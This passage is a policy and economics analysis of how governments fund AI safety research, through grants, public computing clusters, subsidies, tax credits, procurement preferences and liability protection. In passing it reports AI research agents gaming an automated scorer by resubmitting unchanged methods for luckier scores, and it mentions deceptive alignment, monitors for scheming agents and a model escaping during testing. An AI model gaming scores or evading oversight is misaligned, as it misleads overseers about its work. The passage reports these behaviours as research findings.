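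Two smaller British schemes offer grants of up to £200,000. One funds work on protecting society and critical infrastructure from AI failures. The UK AI Security Institute chose 20 projects for it from more than 300 applications. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* gives the scheme's budget. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes the other scheme, which funds research on misuse and on protecting critical systems.

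Canada's program runs through CIFAR, a research organization. It planned to focus at first on known and emerging risks rather than the possibility that AI could threaten humanity's survival (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*). The program awarded 2.4 million Canadian dollars in 2025 (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*). In February 2026 it committed another million to four projects within the Alignment Project, each receiving up to 165,000 dollars a year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). In March CIFAR announced about another million for eight projects in the social sciences and humanities (Davidson, 2026, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*).

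AI companies also pool money for safety research through a fund managed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors have contributed to it since October 2023, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

| Program | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | ARIA |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | UK AI Security Institute |
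| UK systemic safety grants | £8.5 million | Computer Weekly |
| UK Challenge Fund | £5 million | Government Technology |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute research program | 27 million Canadian dollars | Lowey |
| AI Safety Fund | More than 10 million US dollars | Frontier Model Forum |

These programs total about $160 million over several years, at 1.30 US dollars to the pound and 0.70 to the Canadian dollar. This figure is slightly too high because ARIA's and CIFAR's contributions to the Alignment Project are counted twice. It also includes private money, such as the £5.6 million that OpenAI gave to the Alignment Project.

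The total leaves out the United States and the EU, which both buy some safety research through contracts. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, has a research contract with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and takes part in another with the EU's AI Office. It doesn't give the value of either contract.

These programs' budgets are tiny compared with what companies spend on AI. Stargate, a plan for American data centers announced in January 2025, has a headline figure of $500 billion, about 3,000 times the programs' combined budget. That year, Meta reportedly hired one engineer from Apple with a pay package of more than $200 million.

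A comparison with the developers' own safety budgets would be more useful, but companies rarely publish those. A developer that spent $10 billion a year and devoted just 1 percent to safety would have a safety budget of $100 million. The AI Safety Fund is small even by that standard. If its four founding companies had provided all of the roughly $10 million, each would have paid about $2.5 million over three years.

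### Whether public money replaces private money

Crowding out occurs when a subsidy pays for work that a company would otherwise have funded. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* shows how this can happen between the provider of a language model and the firms that build products on it. The provider's safety training benefits all the firms, while a firm's own training benefits only that firm. Higher fees repay the provider for only part of the value it creates. The firms might gain as a group by paying the provider to do more, but each negotiates its fee separately.

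In the model, each firm does this much safety training of its own:

$$k^* = \max(0,\; k_m - n^{\rho})$$

Here $k_m$ is the level of safety at which further training would cost a firm more than it saves. The provider trains on $n$ units of safety data, and $\rho$, a number between 0 and 1, measures how well that training carries over to the firms' tasks. If the provider's contribution $n^{\rho}$ rises by 10, each firm cuts its own by 10, or to zero if it was contributing less than that.

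Suppose there are ten firms, $k_m$ is 100 and $\rho$ is 0.5. A unit of data costs a firm $1,000 and the provider $50, and the provider receives half the value that its training creates for the firms. Doubling the level of safety halves the accident costs that training can prevent. Solving the model for these values gives the following results.

| Subsidy | Provider contributes | Each firm adds | Final safety level | Public cost |
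|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| 37.5% of the provider's costs | 80 | 20 | 100 | $120,000 |
| 71% of the provider's costs | 120 | 0 | 120 | $512,000 |
| 50% of each firm's costs | 25 | 116 | 141 | $582,000 |

The smaller subsidy to the provider, $120,000, makes the products cheaper but no safer. One provider can train a model for ten firms for less than they would spend separately, so the total cost of reaching a level of 100 falls from $625,000 to $520,000.

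Subsidizing the firms works better in this example, even though the provider responds by halving its contribution. With many more firms, the provider would already do all the safety training, and only further support for the provider would help. So a government has to know who is paying for safety before deciding whom to subsidize. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* suggests that the government could recover part of a subsidy to the provider by taxing the companies that benefit.

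The analysis covers everyday failures, such as a travel company's chatbot giving bad legal advice, and excludes catastrophic risks. Subsidies would probably crowd out less private spending on those risks, because companies have little reason to pay to prevent harm to outsiders.

In November 2025, ARIA canceled a planned £18 million award to a nonprofit that was to develop machine-learning abilities for its Safeguarded AI program. David Dalrymple, who then directed the program, said in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models were improving so fast that he expected many of these abilities to arrive "by default". ARIA decided instead to expand its open-source tools for proving that software is correct. A funder bound to its original plan might have spent the £18 million on abilities that AI companies were about to produce anyway.

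Companies can also try to get subsidies for ordinary product development by calling it safety research. A commenter raised this worry about *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI*, a 2025 post by the company AE Studio that calls on governments to support neglected alignment research. Officials would find it hard to tell safety research from product development, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves both its safety and its commercial value.

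Grants to universities and nonprofits avoid some of these problems, because the money doesn't go to the companies whose spending it might replace. The Alignment Project accepts applications from businesses, but a business that has received more than £315,000 of a certain type of British state aid in three years may be ineligible. Grants could still crowd out company spending indirectly if a developer closed a team because a university now published similar work. OpenAI says its contribution to the Alignment Project complements its internal research, but outsiders can't check this without figures for its internal spending before and after the grant.

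### Access to frontier models

Independent researchers often can't study the models that matter most. The Alignment Project offers its grantees cloud computing and credits for using commercial models. The credits let a researcher send a model questions and study its answers, but the researcher usually can't inspect its weights or change how its developer trains it. Grantees can inspect and train an open-weight model, but a method that works on that model may fail on a larger closed one.

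Timing makes this worse. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) notes that outside evaluators often may not get the latest models before release, and that companies find it simpler to run tests themselves. A six-month project that starts with today's best public model could finish after the developer has replaced that model. The UK institute's own staff have priority access to leading models, which may help them advise grantees but doesn't give the grantees the same access.

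A grant that included access to unreleased models would probably produce more useful results. But providing access would place burdens on the developer that the grant doesn't cover, including staff time and the risk that its secrets leak. If only one developer gave researchers access, it would be at a competitive disadvantage, so a funder might have to pay for access or a law might have to require it from every large developer.

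### A funded method that developers adopted

At least one test supported by a pooled fund is now widely used. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* reports that the AI Safety Fund supported SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. The test has 322 questions about problems that arise in virus laboratories, many with photographs or microscope images. It is meant to show whether a model could give practical help with dangerous research. Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialties.

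Ho and Berg, who work at Epoch AI, examined the biological risk tests that eight developers had reported by June 2025. SecureBio's test was among the three most common, and they considered it substantially more informative than the other two. xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had then published nothing about whether they tested for biological risks. Mueller and Donoughe, who lead SecureBio's AI work, reported in February 2026 that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had all cited SecureBio's tests in documents about their models or risk policies.

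This is good evidence that developers will use outside research, though the conditions were favorable. Three of those five companies had helped pay for the fund, and a set of automatically graded questions costs little to run and doesn't make the model slower or less capable. The two Chinese companies in Epoch AI's sample could also have used the published test, but as of mid-2025 there was no sign that they had.

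Tests measure danger without reducing it, but SecureBio has also supplied several developers with lists of dangerous biological topics, which they used to remove material from their training data. Mueller and Donoughe say this work went directly into the design of several frontier models, but they don't say who paid for it. The work shows at least that developers will let an outside group influence training when the method is practical and leaves a model's useful abilities largely intact.

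Some of the best safety research can't become a full public good, because publishing it would help attackers. SecureBio keeps several of its newer tests private and licenses tests to developers. Another grantee of the AI Safety Fund built about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons and had to wait for a review of the prompts' dangers before releasing them. A government that funds such work would have to negotiate access for each developer it trusts, including foreign ones.

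The fund's second group of grants is too recent to judge. In December 2025 it gave more than $5 million to 11 organizations, chosen from over 100 proposals, for projects such as monitors that detect scheming by AI agents (Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*). The Alignment Project made its first awards two months later.

### Joint research between rivals

Developers could also share research costs directly. If A and B each pay half of the $30 million for a new method, neither is at a competitive disadvantage to the other, and they avoid duplicating work. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several other ways rivals could cooperate: testing each other's models, reporting accidents and near misses to each other, pooling computing power for safety work, or agreeing to pause if a model crossed a danger threshold.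 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025.

Felstead argues that such cooperation can find problems that a company's own staff miss and can give each company a stake in the others' safety. An industry body like the Frontier Model Forum can coordinate general principles and some information sharing. Direct agreements between companies allow binding promises and closer technical work.

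Antitrust law, which stops competitors from working together against their customers, limits how much AI companies can cooperate on safety. The four concerns Felstead identifies are agreements to restrict output, fix prices or divide up markets, and exchanges of commercially sensitive information. A shared method for detecting deception raises few of these concerns if the companies don't also exchange prices or product plans. An agreement to delay new models is much riskier because it restricts what customers can buy, even if the purpose is safety.

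Uncertainty about antitrust law may prevent even harmless joint projects. For more than two decades, joint guidelines from the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission recognized that cooperation between competitors can benefit consumers. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in 2024. That year, Anthropic asked regulators to explain what kinds of safety cooperation the law allows. Felstead thinks the fear of an investigation can deter companies even when they have done nothing illegal.

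He recommends new official guidance and legislation modeled on existing American rules for joint research and information sharing. According to the EU's existing regulation on joint research, the benefits are likely to be greatest when partners bring complementary skills or assets. A narrow American safe harbor that protected joint safety tests, but not agreements on release dates or prices, would address much of the suspicion that Hanley and Rao expressed about a broad exemption.

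Public funding avoids most of the legal problem. When a government pays a university to find a method and publish it, the developers don't have to agree on anything with each other. They can still contribute money, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft do to the Alignment Project, while the institute runs the selection. Publication also gives the results to companies that never joined, whereas partners in a private project may keep the results to themselves and gain an advantage over other companies. The drawback is that an outside team lacks the internal data that two developers working together could provide.

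### Research that turns the tax into a benefit

The case for funding safety research is strongest if the research can make safety profitable. *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI* compares alignment to solar power, which cost about $100 per watt in the 1970s and now costs less than 30 cents. Public support and larger production made solar cheap enough that people choose it even if they don't care about the environment. The post's main example from AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's judgments of its answers. Researchers first developed it for alignment, but nearly all leading developers now use it because it makes their products better.

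The post lists ten more recent studies. In one, researchers averaged a model's weights from before and after alignment training. The averaged model kept more of its original ability than models aligned to a similar degree with more complicated techniques. In another, human judges preferred feedback from a small model trained to criticize other models' answers over feedback from much larger models.

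The list is less persuasive than it looks. Four of the ten studies mainly report better performance in mathematics, reasoning or planning, which doesn't necessarily make a model less likely to help build a weapon. According to the post itself, these methods are very unlikely to be enough for superintelligent systems, and more capable models may find new ways around human oversight.

Public money is probably most useful for safety methods that are too expensive to use now but could become cheap, such as close monitoring of every action an AI agent takes. Solar power is a precedent, since companies had little reason to pay for decades of research before panels became competitive, but needed much less help afterwards. A safety method that already increases profits needs no subsidy, because developers will adopt it anyway.

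Suppose public research improves the $5 million method so that it also brings each user $8 million a year in extra revenue. C now adopts it to make money, even if C is a foreign company beyond the reach of domestic law, and A is no longer at a competitive disadvantage to C. A doesn't gain an advantage either, because everyone has the same improvement. That gives a developer a reason not to pay for the research on its own, so even profitable safety methods may need public money to get started.

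## Public computing power for safety work

Safety experiments compete with product work for a developer's limited stock of chips, and even a developer with the money to buy more may need months to add them. An experiment that occupies 1,000 chips for a month uses 720,000 chip-hours that the developer could have used for its next model.

University researchers don't have to compete with product teams for chips, but their universities have few of them. California Compute, a coalition that campaigns for a public computing cluster, estimates that academics' share of large-scale AI projects has fallen from 60 percent a decade ago to almost zero. It also estimates that the largest academic model used 1 percent as much computing power as the largest industry model.

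Extra chips only help if researchers have good experiments to run on them. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has far more promising research directions than researchers to pursue them. AI agents that do research could make computing power the bottleneck instead of people, because running more agents mostly takes more chips.

### Turning chips into safety results

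In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten known failures in small open-weight models. The failures included deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. A monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using test data or copying a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a high-end Nvidia chip, and a separate program scored the model. The agents shared their results and kept trying new methods for up to 48 hours.

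The score combined three to five safety tests. For each test, the program measured how much of the gap the new method closed between the original model's score and a perfect score. It then took the geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. It also disqualified methods that clearly reduced the model's general abilities.

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea for each one after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the human researchers closed 20 percent. The comparison favors the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results.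 The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck.

An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960. At half an hour each, the study's 1,601 methods needed about 800 chip-hours of training, or five weeks on a single chip. Scoring the models took additional machine time, but a university could afford research on this scale.

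More serious failures may take much more computing power to study. Chen and colleagues warn that some may appear only when an AI works on a task for days, so researchers would need many long runs to observe them. If each attempt took 1,000 chips for a day, 150 attempts would use 3.6 million chip-hours instead of 75. Safety could then improve more slowly than capability, which is easier to measure.

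The researchers also tried a more realistic task, in which Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions and raised the early version's safety score to 65 percent. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. Both scores cover only the ten failures in the study.

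A second monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2026) worry more about honest mistakes. Much alignment research has no clear test of success, so both people and agents could miss an error and trust a model they had failed to align. More chips wouldn't solve this problem and might produce flawed results faster than people could check them. Public computing power is therefore most useful for safety problems that researchers can already measure well.

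### Public facilities in late 2026

Britain and the United States each offer researchers several thousand advanced chips. The EU has a network of supercomputing centers called AI factories, and California is still planning its public cluster, CalCompute.

| Facility | Size | Who may apply | How applicants get time | Share for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Research Resource | 5,448 chips in Isambard-AI, plus a second machine | UK universities, companies and other organizations | Several routes, one with a partial lottery | The UK AI Security Institute has a share of unknown size |
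| US National AI Research Resource | Equivalent to about 5,000 H100 chips | US researchers and educators | Monthly allocation | None known |
| CalCompute | Not built | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| EU AI factories | 15 planned by 2026 | Researchers and companies | Calls for applications | None known |

Isambard-AI, in Bristol, is Britain's most powerful public computing facility. In Cambridge, Zenith replaced Dawn in October 2026, according to *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, a page from UKRI, the national research funding agency. The government has committed £1 billion to increase the capacity of the AI Research Resource (AIRR) twentyfold by 2030, to address what *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* calls an "acute under-provision" of public computing power.

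The smallest British awards offer up to 10,000 chip-hours over three months, the equivalent of fewer than five chips running nonstop. Small and medium-sized companies can apply for twice as much. UKRI sorts applications for the smallest awards into three tiers, gives priority to newcomers and partly randomizes the final choice. Successful applicants receive computing time but no money for staff.

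The largest awards offer up to 1.4 million chip-hours over six or twelve months, less than half of what the 150 day-long attempts would need. These awards favor scientific fields such as nuclear fusion and medical research, and AI safety isn't among the priorities in UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*. A presentation from STFC (2024), a British research council, lists the government's AI safety institute among the bodies with a share of Isambard's time, but the size of that share doesn't seem to be public.

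The American resource connects existing machines instead of building a new one. The National Science Foundation (NSF) counts more than 25 private partners, and GovExec (2026) names Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among them. The resource began as a two-year pilot in January 2024 and is now becoming permanent. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that it has served about 900 research teams and educators, and that NSF is paying $35 million over five years for a center to run it. Its goals include AI "interpretability, security and trust", but it also serves fields from biomedicine to materials science. The estimate of 5,000 chips comes from California Compute, and the monthly allocation comes from *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), a post on the company blog of Granted.

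CalCompute has a legal basis but no state funding. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) calls for a plan by January 1, 2027, for a computing cluster, preferably within the University of California, but that part of the law takes effect only if legislators fund it. According to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026), legislators left CalCompute out of the budget in May 2026, and an independent group formed a consortium to write the plan with the state's approval. A funding appeal on Manifund, a website for financing projects, treats the question of who may use CalCompute, and for what, as open.

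In November, California's Government Operations Agency recommended letting independent researchers use CalCompute to test advanced models and their safeguards. A surcharge on the fees that developers pay to independent safety verifiers would fund this work. If verification becomes compulsory, as the agency also proposes, every developer bound by the law would contribute. If it stays voluntary, only developers that choose outside checks would pay the surcharge, which would increase their competitive penalty.

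Europe's AI factories are free for researchers. *California Compute* lists a budget of 7 billion euros for 2021 to 2027, which also covers the EU's wider supercomputing program.

All of these facilities are small compared with a leading company's fleet. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in January 2024 that the company would have about 350,000 H100 chips by the end of the year. That is about 64 times as many as Isambard-AI has, and the chips are of the same generation. A facility 20 times the size of Isambard-AI would have about 109,000 chips, less than a third of Meta's planned fleet. If Meta devoted 5 percent of that fleet to safety, it would use 17,500 chips, more than three times as many as Isambard-AI has.

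Much like cash grants, public machines of this size can reduce the competitive penalty mainly by helping outside researchers find cheaper safety methods that every developer can use. They couldn't take over a frontier developer's own safety work.

### When cheaper computing power makes AI safer

A government could instead subsidize the developers' own computing power. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy computing power at a price $r$ and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's performance is

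$$p = B X_p^{\beta}$$

and its safety is

$$s = A X_s^{\alpha} p^{-\theta}$$

Here $X_p$ and $X_s$ are the amounts of computing power used for performance and safety. The constants $B$ and $A$ measure how productive each kind of work is, while $\beta$ and $\alpha$ measure how strongly each responds to more computing power. The most important number is $\theta$, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A high $\theta$ means a large alignment tax.

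The model defines a developer's safety, $s$, as its odds of avoiding a disaster, so it avoids causing one with probability $s/(1+s)$. Its chance of winning the race is its share of all developers' performance. The winner receives a prize unless there is a disaster, which harms everyone. In one version, any developer can cause the disaster, and in another only the winner can.

If identical developers all face the same price, cheaper computing power makes them safer when $\theta$ is below $\alpha/\beta$ and less safe when it is above. Combining the two equations shows why. If a developer multiplies both uses of computing power by $c$, its safety odds change by a factor of

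$$c^{\alpha-\theta\beta}$$

Suppose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5, and a developer starts with 9-to-1 odds of avoiding disaster, or a 90 percent chance. A subsidy leads it to quadruple the computing power it puts into each use. If $\theta$ is 0.5, its chance of avoiding disaster rises to 93 percent. If $\theta$ is 2, the odds halve and the chance falls to 82 percent, even though the developer uses four times as much computing power for safety.

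Nobody has a reliable estimate of $\theta$ for frontier models, so a government that made all computing power cheaper, for example by subsidizing data centers, couldn't be sure that it was improving safety.

Subsidizing a single developer is also risky. In the model, a very large subsidy makes a disaster extremely unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the leader can concentrate on safety. But this works only if the leader mainly wants to win. A leader that also wants advanced AI sooner for its own sake may spend the extra computing power on speed. A smaller subsidy can reduce safety by helping the recipient race without driving its rivals out.

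Subsidizing the most careful developer doesn't solve this problem. Jensen and colleagues find that such a subsidy reliably helps only when the developer thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does and when only the winner can cause a disaster. If the developers instead disagree about how bad a disaster would be, subsidizing the less worried one is often better. That developer then feels less pressure to cut safety, and its more careful rival is less inclined to do so in response. The researchers tested these claims numerically for many combinations of parameter values but did not prove them.

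All these subsidies reduce the price of computing power for any purpose. Jensen and colleagues leave contracts that exchange a discount for a promised level of safety to future work, but their equations suggest how such a subsidy would differ. Raising $X_s$ while $X_p$ stays the same improves safety for any value of $\theta$. Keeping $X_p$ the same is difficult because safer models make winning more valuable, so developers may race harder, as they do in Gan's model.

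The form of the subsidy also matters. Suppose a developer would buy 5,000 chips for safety work, and the government gives it 2,000 that it may use only for that work. In Jensen and colleagues' model, the developer can buy as many chips as it wants at a fixed price, so it would buy only 3,000 and do the same safety work for less money. A discount on every safety chip would give it more reason to expand that work, because each additional chip would cost less.

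### When public chips free private ones

Suppose a lab uses 5 percent of its 100,000 chips for safety, and the government lends it another 2,000 for safety research. Additionality is the share of those 2,000 chips that adds to the lab's total safety work. If chips are scarce, a developer that receives such a loan is more likely to move its own chips to other work than to buy fewer.

| What the lab does | Own chips for safety | Public chips for safety | Total for safety | Own chips for other work | Additionality |
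|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receives no public chips | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 95,000 | – |
| Keeps its own safety work | 5,000 | 2,000 | 7,000 | 95,000 | 100% |
| Moves 1,500 chips to capability research | 3,500 | 2,000 | 5,500 | 96,500 | 25% |
| Moves 2,000 chips to capability research | 3,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 97,000 | 0% |

In the last row, taxpayers have in effect given the lab 2,000 chips for capability research. Inspecting the public machines wouldn't reveal this, because they do run safety experiments. An auditor also has to examine the lab's own chips.

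The government could require the lab to keep using at least 5 percent of its own chips for safety. A percentage works better than a fixed number because labs add chips. If the lab expanded to 200,000 chips, a fixed minimum of 5,000 would let its safety share fall to 2.5 percent. The minimum should be based on the lab's safety share during a period before the government announced the program, so that the lab can't cut its safety work first to get a lower minimum.

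The contract also needs a definition of safety research, so the lab can't count ordinary product development as safety work. Computing clusters usually keep logs of which job used which chips and for how long. An auditor could compare these logs with the lab's reports and examine a sample of the jobs. Illinois's audits from 2028 generally wouldn't cover this, unless a developer had promised a minimum safety share in its published framework.

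Penalties have to reflect the value of the chips. At $3 per chip-hour, a year's use of 1,500 chips is worth about $39 million, so a $1 million fine would hardly matter. The government could demand repayment at the market price plus a penalty large enough to offset the chance that auditors miss the breach.

Even a perfect audit can't show what the lab would have done without the subsidy. It may have planned to raise its own safety share to 7 percent, but stayed at 5 percent because it received the 2,000 public chips. It would still meet the minimum, but the subsidy would not have increased the total computing power used for safety work.

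A matching rule reduces this problem by giving the lab one public chip for each chip of its own that it adds to safety work above the baseline. To receive 2,000 public chips, the lab would have to raise its own safety total from 5,000 to 7,000, making 9,000 in total. But it would then have 2,000 fewer chips for other work, which is a competitive penalty against rivals that don't take part, so it might decline. And a lab that had already planned the increase would get the public chips without changing its plans.

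UKRI already makes companies share the cost of projects on its machines. Public computing time can cover at most half of a large company's costs for a feasibility study or industrial research, and a quarter for experimental development. The limits for small companies are 70 and 45 percent. A company could, however, count the cost of staff it would have employed anyway toward its share.

California's agency proposes giving the chips to universities and independent testers. This limits crowding out, just as grants to them do, but a minimum for each developer's own safety work would still be useful.

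## Government purchasing, tax credits and liability protection as rewards for safety

A government can offer contracts, tax credits or protection from lawsuits to developers that meet a safety standard. Unlike a mandate, which binds every developer the law covers, these rewards are optional, and each developer decides whether they are worth the cost of meeting the standard. Developers that decline keep their lower costs, so a reward removes the competitive penalty only if it fully repays the developers that accept.

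### When a reward covers its cost

A profit-driven developer opts in if

$$mG + T + L > cR$$

$G$ is the extra public sales the developer wins each year by qualifying, and $m$ is the profit on each dollar of those sales before safety costs. $T$ is any tax credit, and $L$ is the legal cost the developer expects to avoid. On the other side, $R$ is its total yearly sales and $c$ is the safety cost per dollar of sales. The safety cost applies to all sales because developers generally sell much the same model to everyone.

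Suppose two developers each sell $10 billion a year at a margin of 50 percent, and safety costs 2 percent of sales.

| | Small public share | Large public share |
|---|---|---|
| Public sales won by qualifying | $200 million | $2 billion |
| Profit on those sales | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Safety cost across all sales | $200 million | $200 million |
| Net result | Loses $100 million | Gains $800 million |

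Without a credit or legal protection, the break-even public share is $c/m$, which is 4 percent here. At a margin of 10 percent, it would be 20 percent.

The developer with the small public share can spend less by building a separate version for the government. It then pays for safety only on those sales, spending $4 million to earn $100 million, and its other customers keep the less safe model. A buyer that wants to improve safety across the whole market has to set conditions for everything the developer sells, which makes qualifying expensive again.

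A fixed amount of government work is also worth less to each developer as more of them qualify. If four similar developers share $2 billion of sales equally, each earns $250 million in profit, enough to cover the safety cost. If six share it, each earns $167 million, which is less than the safety cost.

### Minimum standards, points and price preferences

The simplest approach is to set a minimum safety standard for bidders. Every bidder bears the cost of meeting it and can include that cost in the price, so within that contract the standard works like a common rule. But bidders gain nothing by exceeding it.

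Buyers that award points for safety when scoring bids can reward a developer that does more for safety, if those points carry enough weight. Suppose developer A offers a safer model for $110 million and developer B offers an equally useful one for $100 million. The buyer gives up to 60 points for price, 30 for quality and 10 for safety, with full price points for the cheapest bid and proportionally fewer for the others. A gets 54.5 points for price and 10 for safety, while B gets 60 and 4, so A wins by half a point. If the buyer moves five points from safety to price and halves the safety scores to match, B wins by almost three points.

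With a price preference, the buyer treats A's $110 million bid as 10 percent lower when comparing offers, so it counts as $99 million and wins. The government still pays A $110 million. American agencies already use this method to favor domestic goods, usually by adding at least 20 percent to the price of a competing foreign bid.

### The "catalytic regulation" proposal

Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, makes the fullest recent case for rewards in *Catalytic Regulation* (2026). Arbel thinks rewards are more realistic than mandates while American politicians see AI mainly as a race with China. Rewards could also produce the tests and methods that a later mandate would need.

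The first proposal is a tax credit for safety research, modeled on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which subsidized work on treatments for rare diseases. Drug companies already had plenty of money, but the credit led them to spend more of it on rare diseases. Arbel sees the same problem in how AI companies allocate resources, noting that OpenAI promised its safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured at the time but gave the team 1 to 2 percent.

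The cost of such a credit depends heavily on its baseline, the level of spending above which it applies. Suppose a developer already spends $90 million on safety research and a 20 percent credit persuades it to spend $100 million. A credit on the full $100 million costs taxpayers $20 million for $10 million of extra work. A credit on only the $10 million increase costs $2 million and gives the developer the same incentive to spend each additional dollar.

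Arbel would rely on audits and formal attestations to stop companies from passing off ordinary development as safety research. Arbel also thinks companies would have little reason to divert modest subsidies through elaborate schemes, since they already invest heavily in capability. That seems too optimistic, because under a 20 percent credit with no baseline, a company could collect $200 million by relabeling $1 billion of existing work.

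Arbel's second credit would go to customers. A business that bought a certified AI service might get back 10 percent of the price. In the first section's example, the credit would cut developer A's effective price from $11 to $9.90, just below the $10 that the foreign developer C charges without screening. Unlike a domestic mandate on developers, the credit would also give C a reason to start screening, because C's customers would then get the credit too. Arbel cites as a precedent American support for energy-efficient products, which led foreign manufacturers to redesign what they sold in the United States.

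This credit would cost the government $1 billion a year for a developer with $10 billion of eligible sales, about six times the combined multi-year budget of the safety research programs described earlier. Customers outside the United States wouldn't receive it, so A would still be at a disadvantage abroad. Certification would also be difficult, because Arbel wants it to cover properties such as resistance to deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's goals. Nobody has a dependable test for that. Arbel would start with common-sense requirements and update them once or twice a year.

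The third proposal is an "AI Safety Charter" for companies that lead on safety. They would get priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances, simpler compliance and access to government data for safety research. Arbel would also let companies patent safety methods, provided they licensed them to everyone on fair terms and for modest royalties. If a developer spent $30 million on a method and four rivals each paid $6 million to use it, all five would bear the same research cost. But a royalty also gives a careless rival another reason not to use the method.

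Finally, Arbel proposes rewarding safety with prestige, through a public safety leaderboard and a presidential medal for perhaps three organizations a year. The Baldrige award for quality carries no cash prize, yet an analysis for the US government's standards institute estimated its benefits at 820 times its costs. Workplaces in a federal recognition program for safety have injury rates about half their industries' averages. Neither figure measures the effect of the honor itself, since well-run companies are more likely to apply.

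A developer can train a model to do well on a leaderboard's tests without making it safer in use, although Arbel argues that prestige is hard to fake. Arbel also notes that many safety benchmarks largely track general capability. A leaderboard built on those benchmarks would honor the most capable model, and public buyers who used them to score bids would pay extra largely for capability.

### Certification in return for legal protection

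Legal protection costs the treasury little and doesn't depend on how much the government buys. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a government commission that would license private bodies to set safety standards. A developer could choose one of these bodies, meet its standards and undergo an annual audit. In return, people harmed by a user's misuse of the developer's model could not sue the developer for damages in tort, the law covering wrongful injury and loss.

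The liability protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct, or harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as an experimental system that escapes during testing. Civil rights and consumer protection laws would still apply. A certifier could withdraw the protection from a developer that stopped complying.

Ball defends the exchange by comparing AI to other basic technologies. Fraud victims can't sue the phone company whose lines a swindler used, and Ball thinks intelligence has even more possible misuses than a telephone network. He also worries that judges and juries without technical expertise would otherwise write the first AI safety standards, one unusual case at a time.

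A developer that can choose its certifier may look for the most lenient one. To counter this, Ball proposes letting the commission revoke a negligent certifier's license, which would end the protection of every developer it had certified. If A and B share a certifier that overlooks B's carelessness, A could lose its protection too, so A has a reason to choose a stricter certifier. But officials might hesitate to impose such a broad penalty on a certifier with several large clients.

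Developers would be more likely to join if they expected larger losses from lawsuits. If a developer expects a 2 percent chance each year of a $5 billion judgment, full protection is worth $100 million a year, which exactly covers the shortfall of the developer with the small public share. If the chance is 0.2 percent, protection is worth only $10 million a year and that developer stays out. Liability protection therefore works as a reward only if legislators leave uncertified developers exposed to serious liability.

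The savings come partly from victims, who lose a possible source of compensation. Ball suggests weaker versions of the protection that would leave victims with more of their rights. The protection could apply only to incidents below a limit such as $500 million of property damage. Alternatively, courts could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care but let victims prove otherwise. Ball expects the second version might deter some companies from taking part.

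### What governments ask of AI suppliers

Current purchasing rules do little to reward work on catastrophic risks. In April 2025, the White House budget office issued two memoranda on federal AI. One requires agencies to test and monitor the AI they use for high-impact decisions. The other directs them to protect government data, avoid dependence on one supplier and prefer American products. A third, issued in December 2025, requires suppliers of language models to follow "unbiased AI principles" of truthfulness and ideological neutrality.

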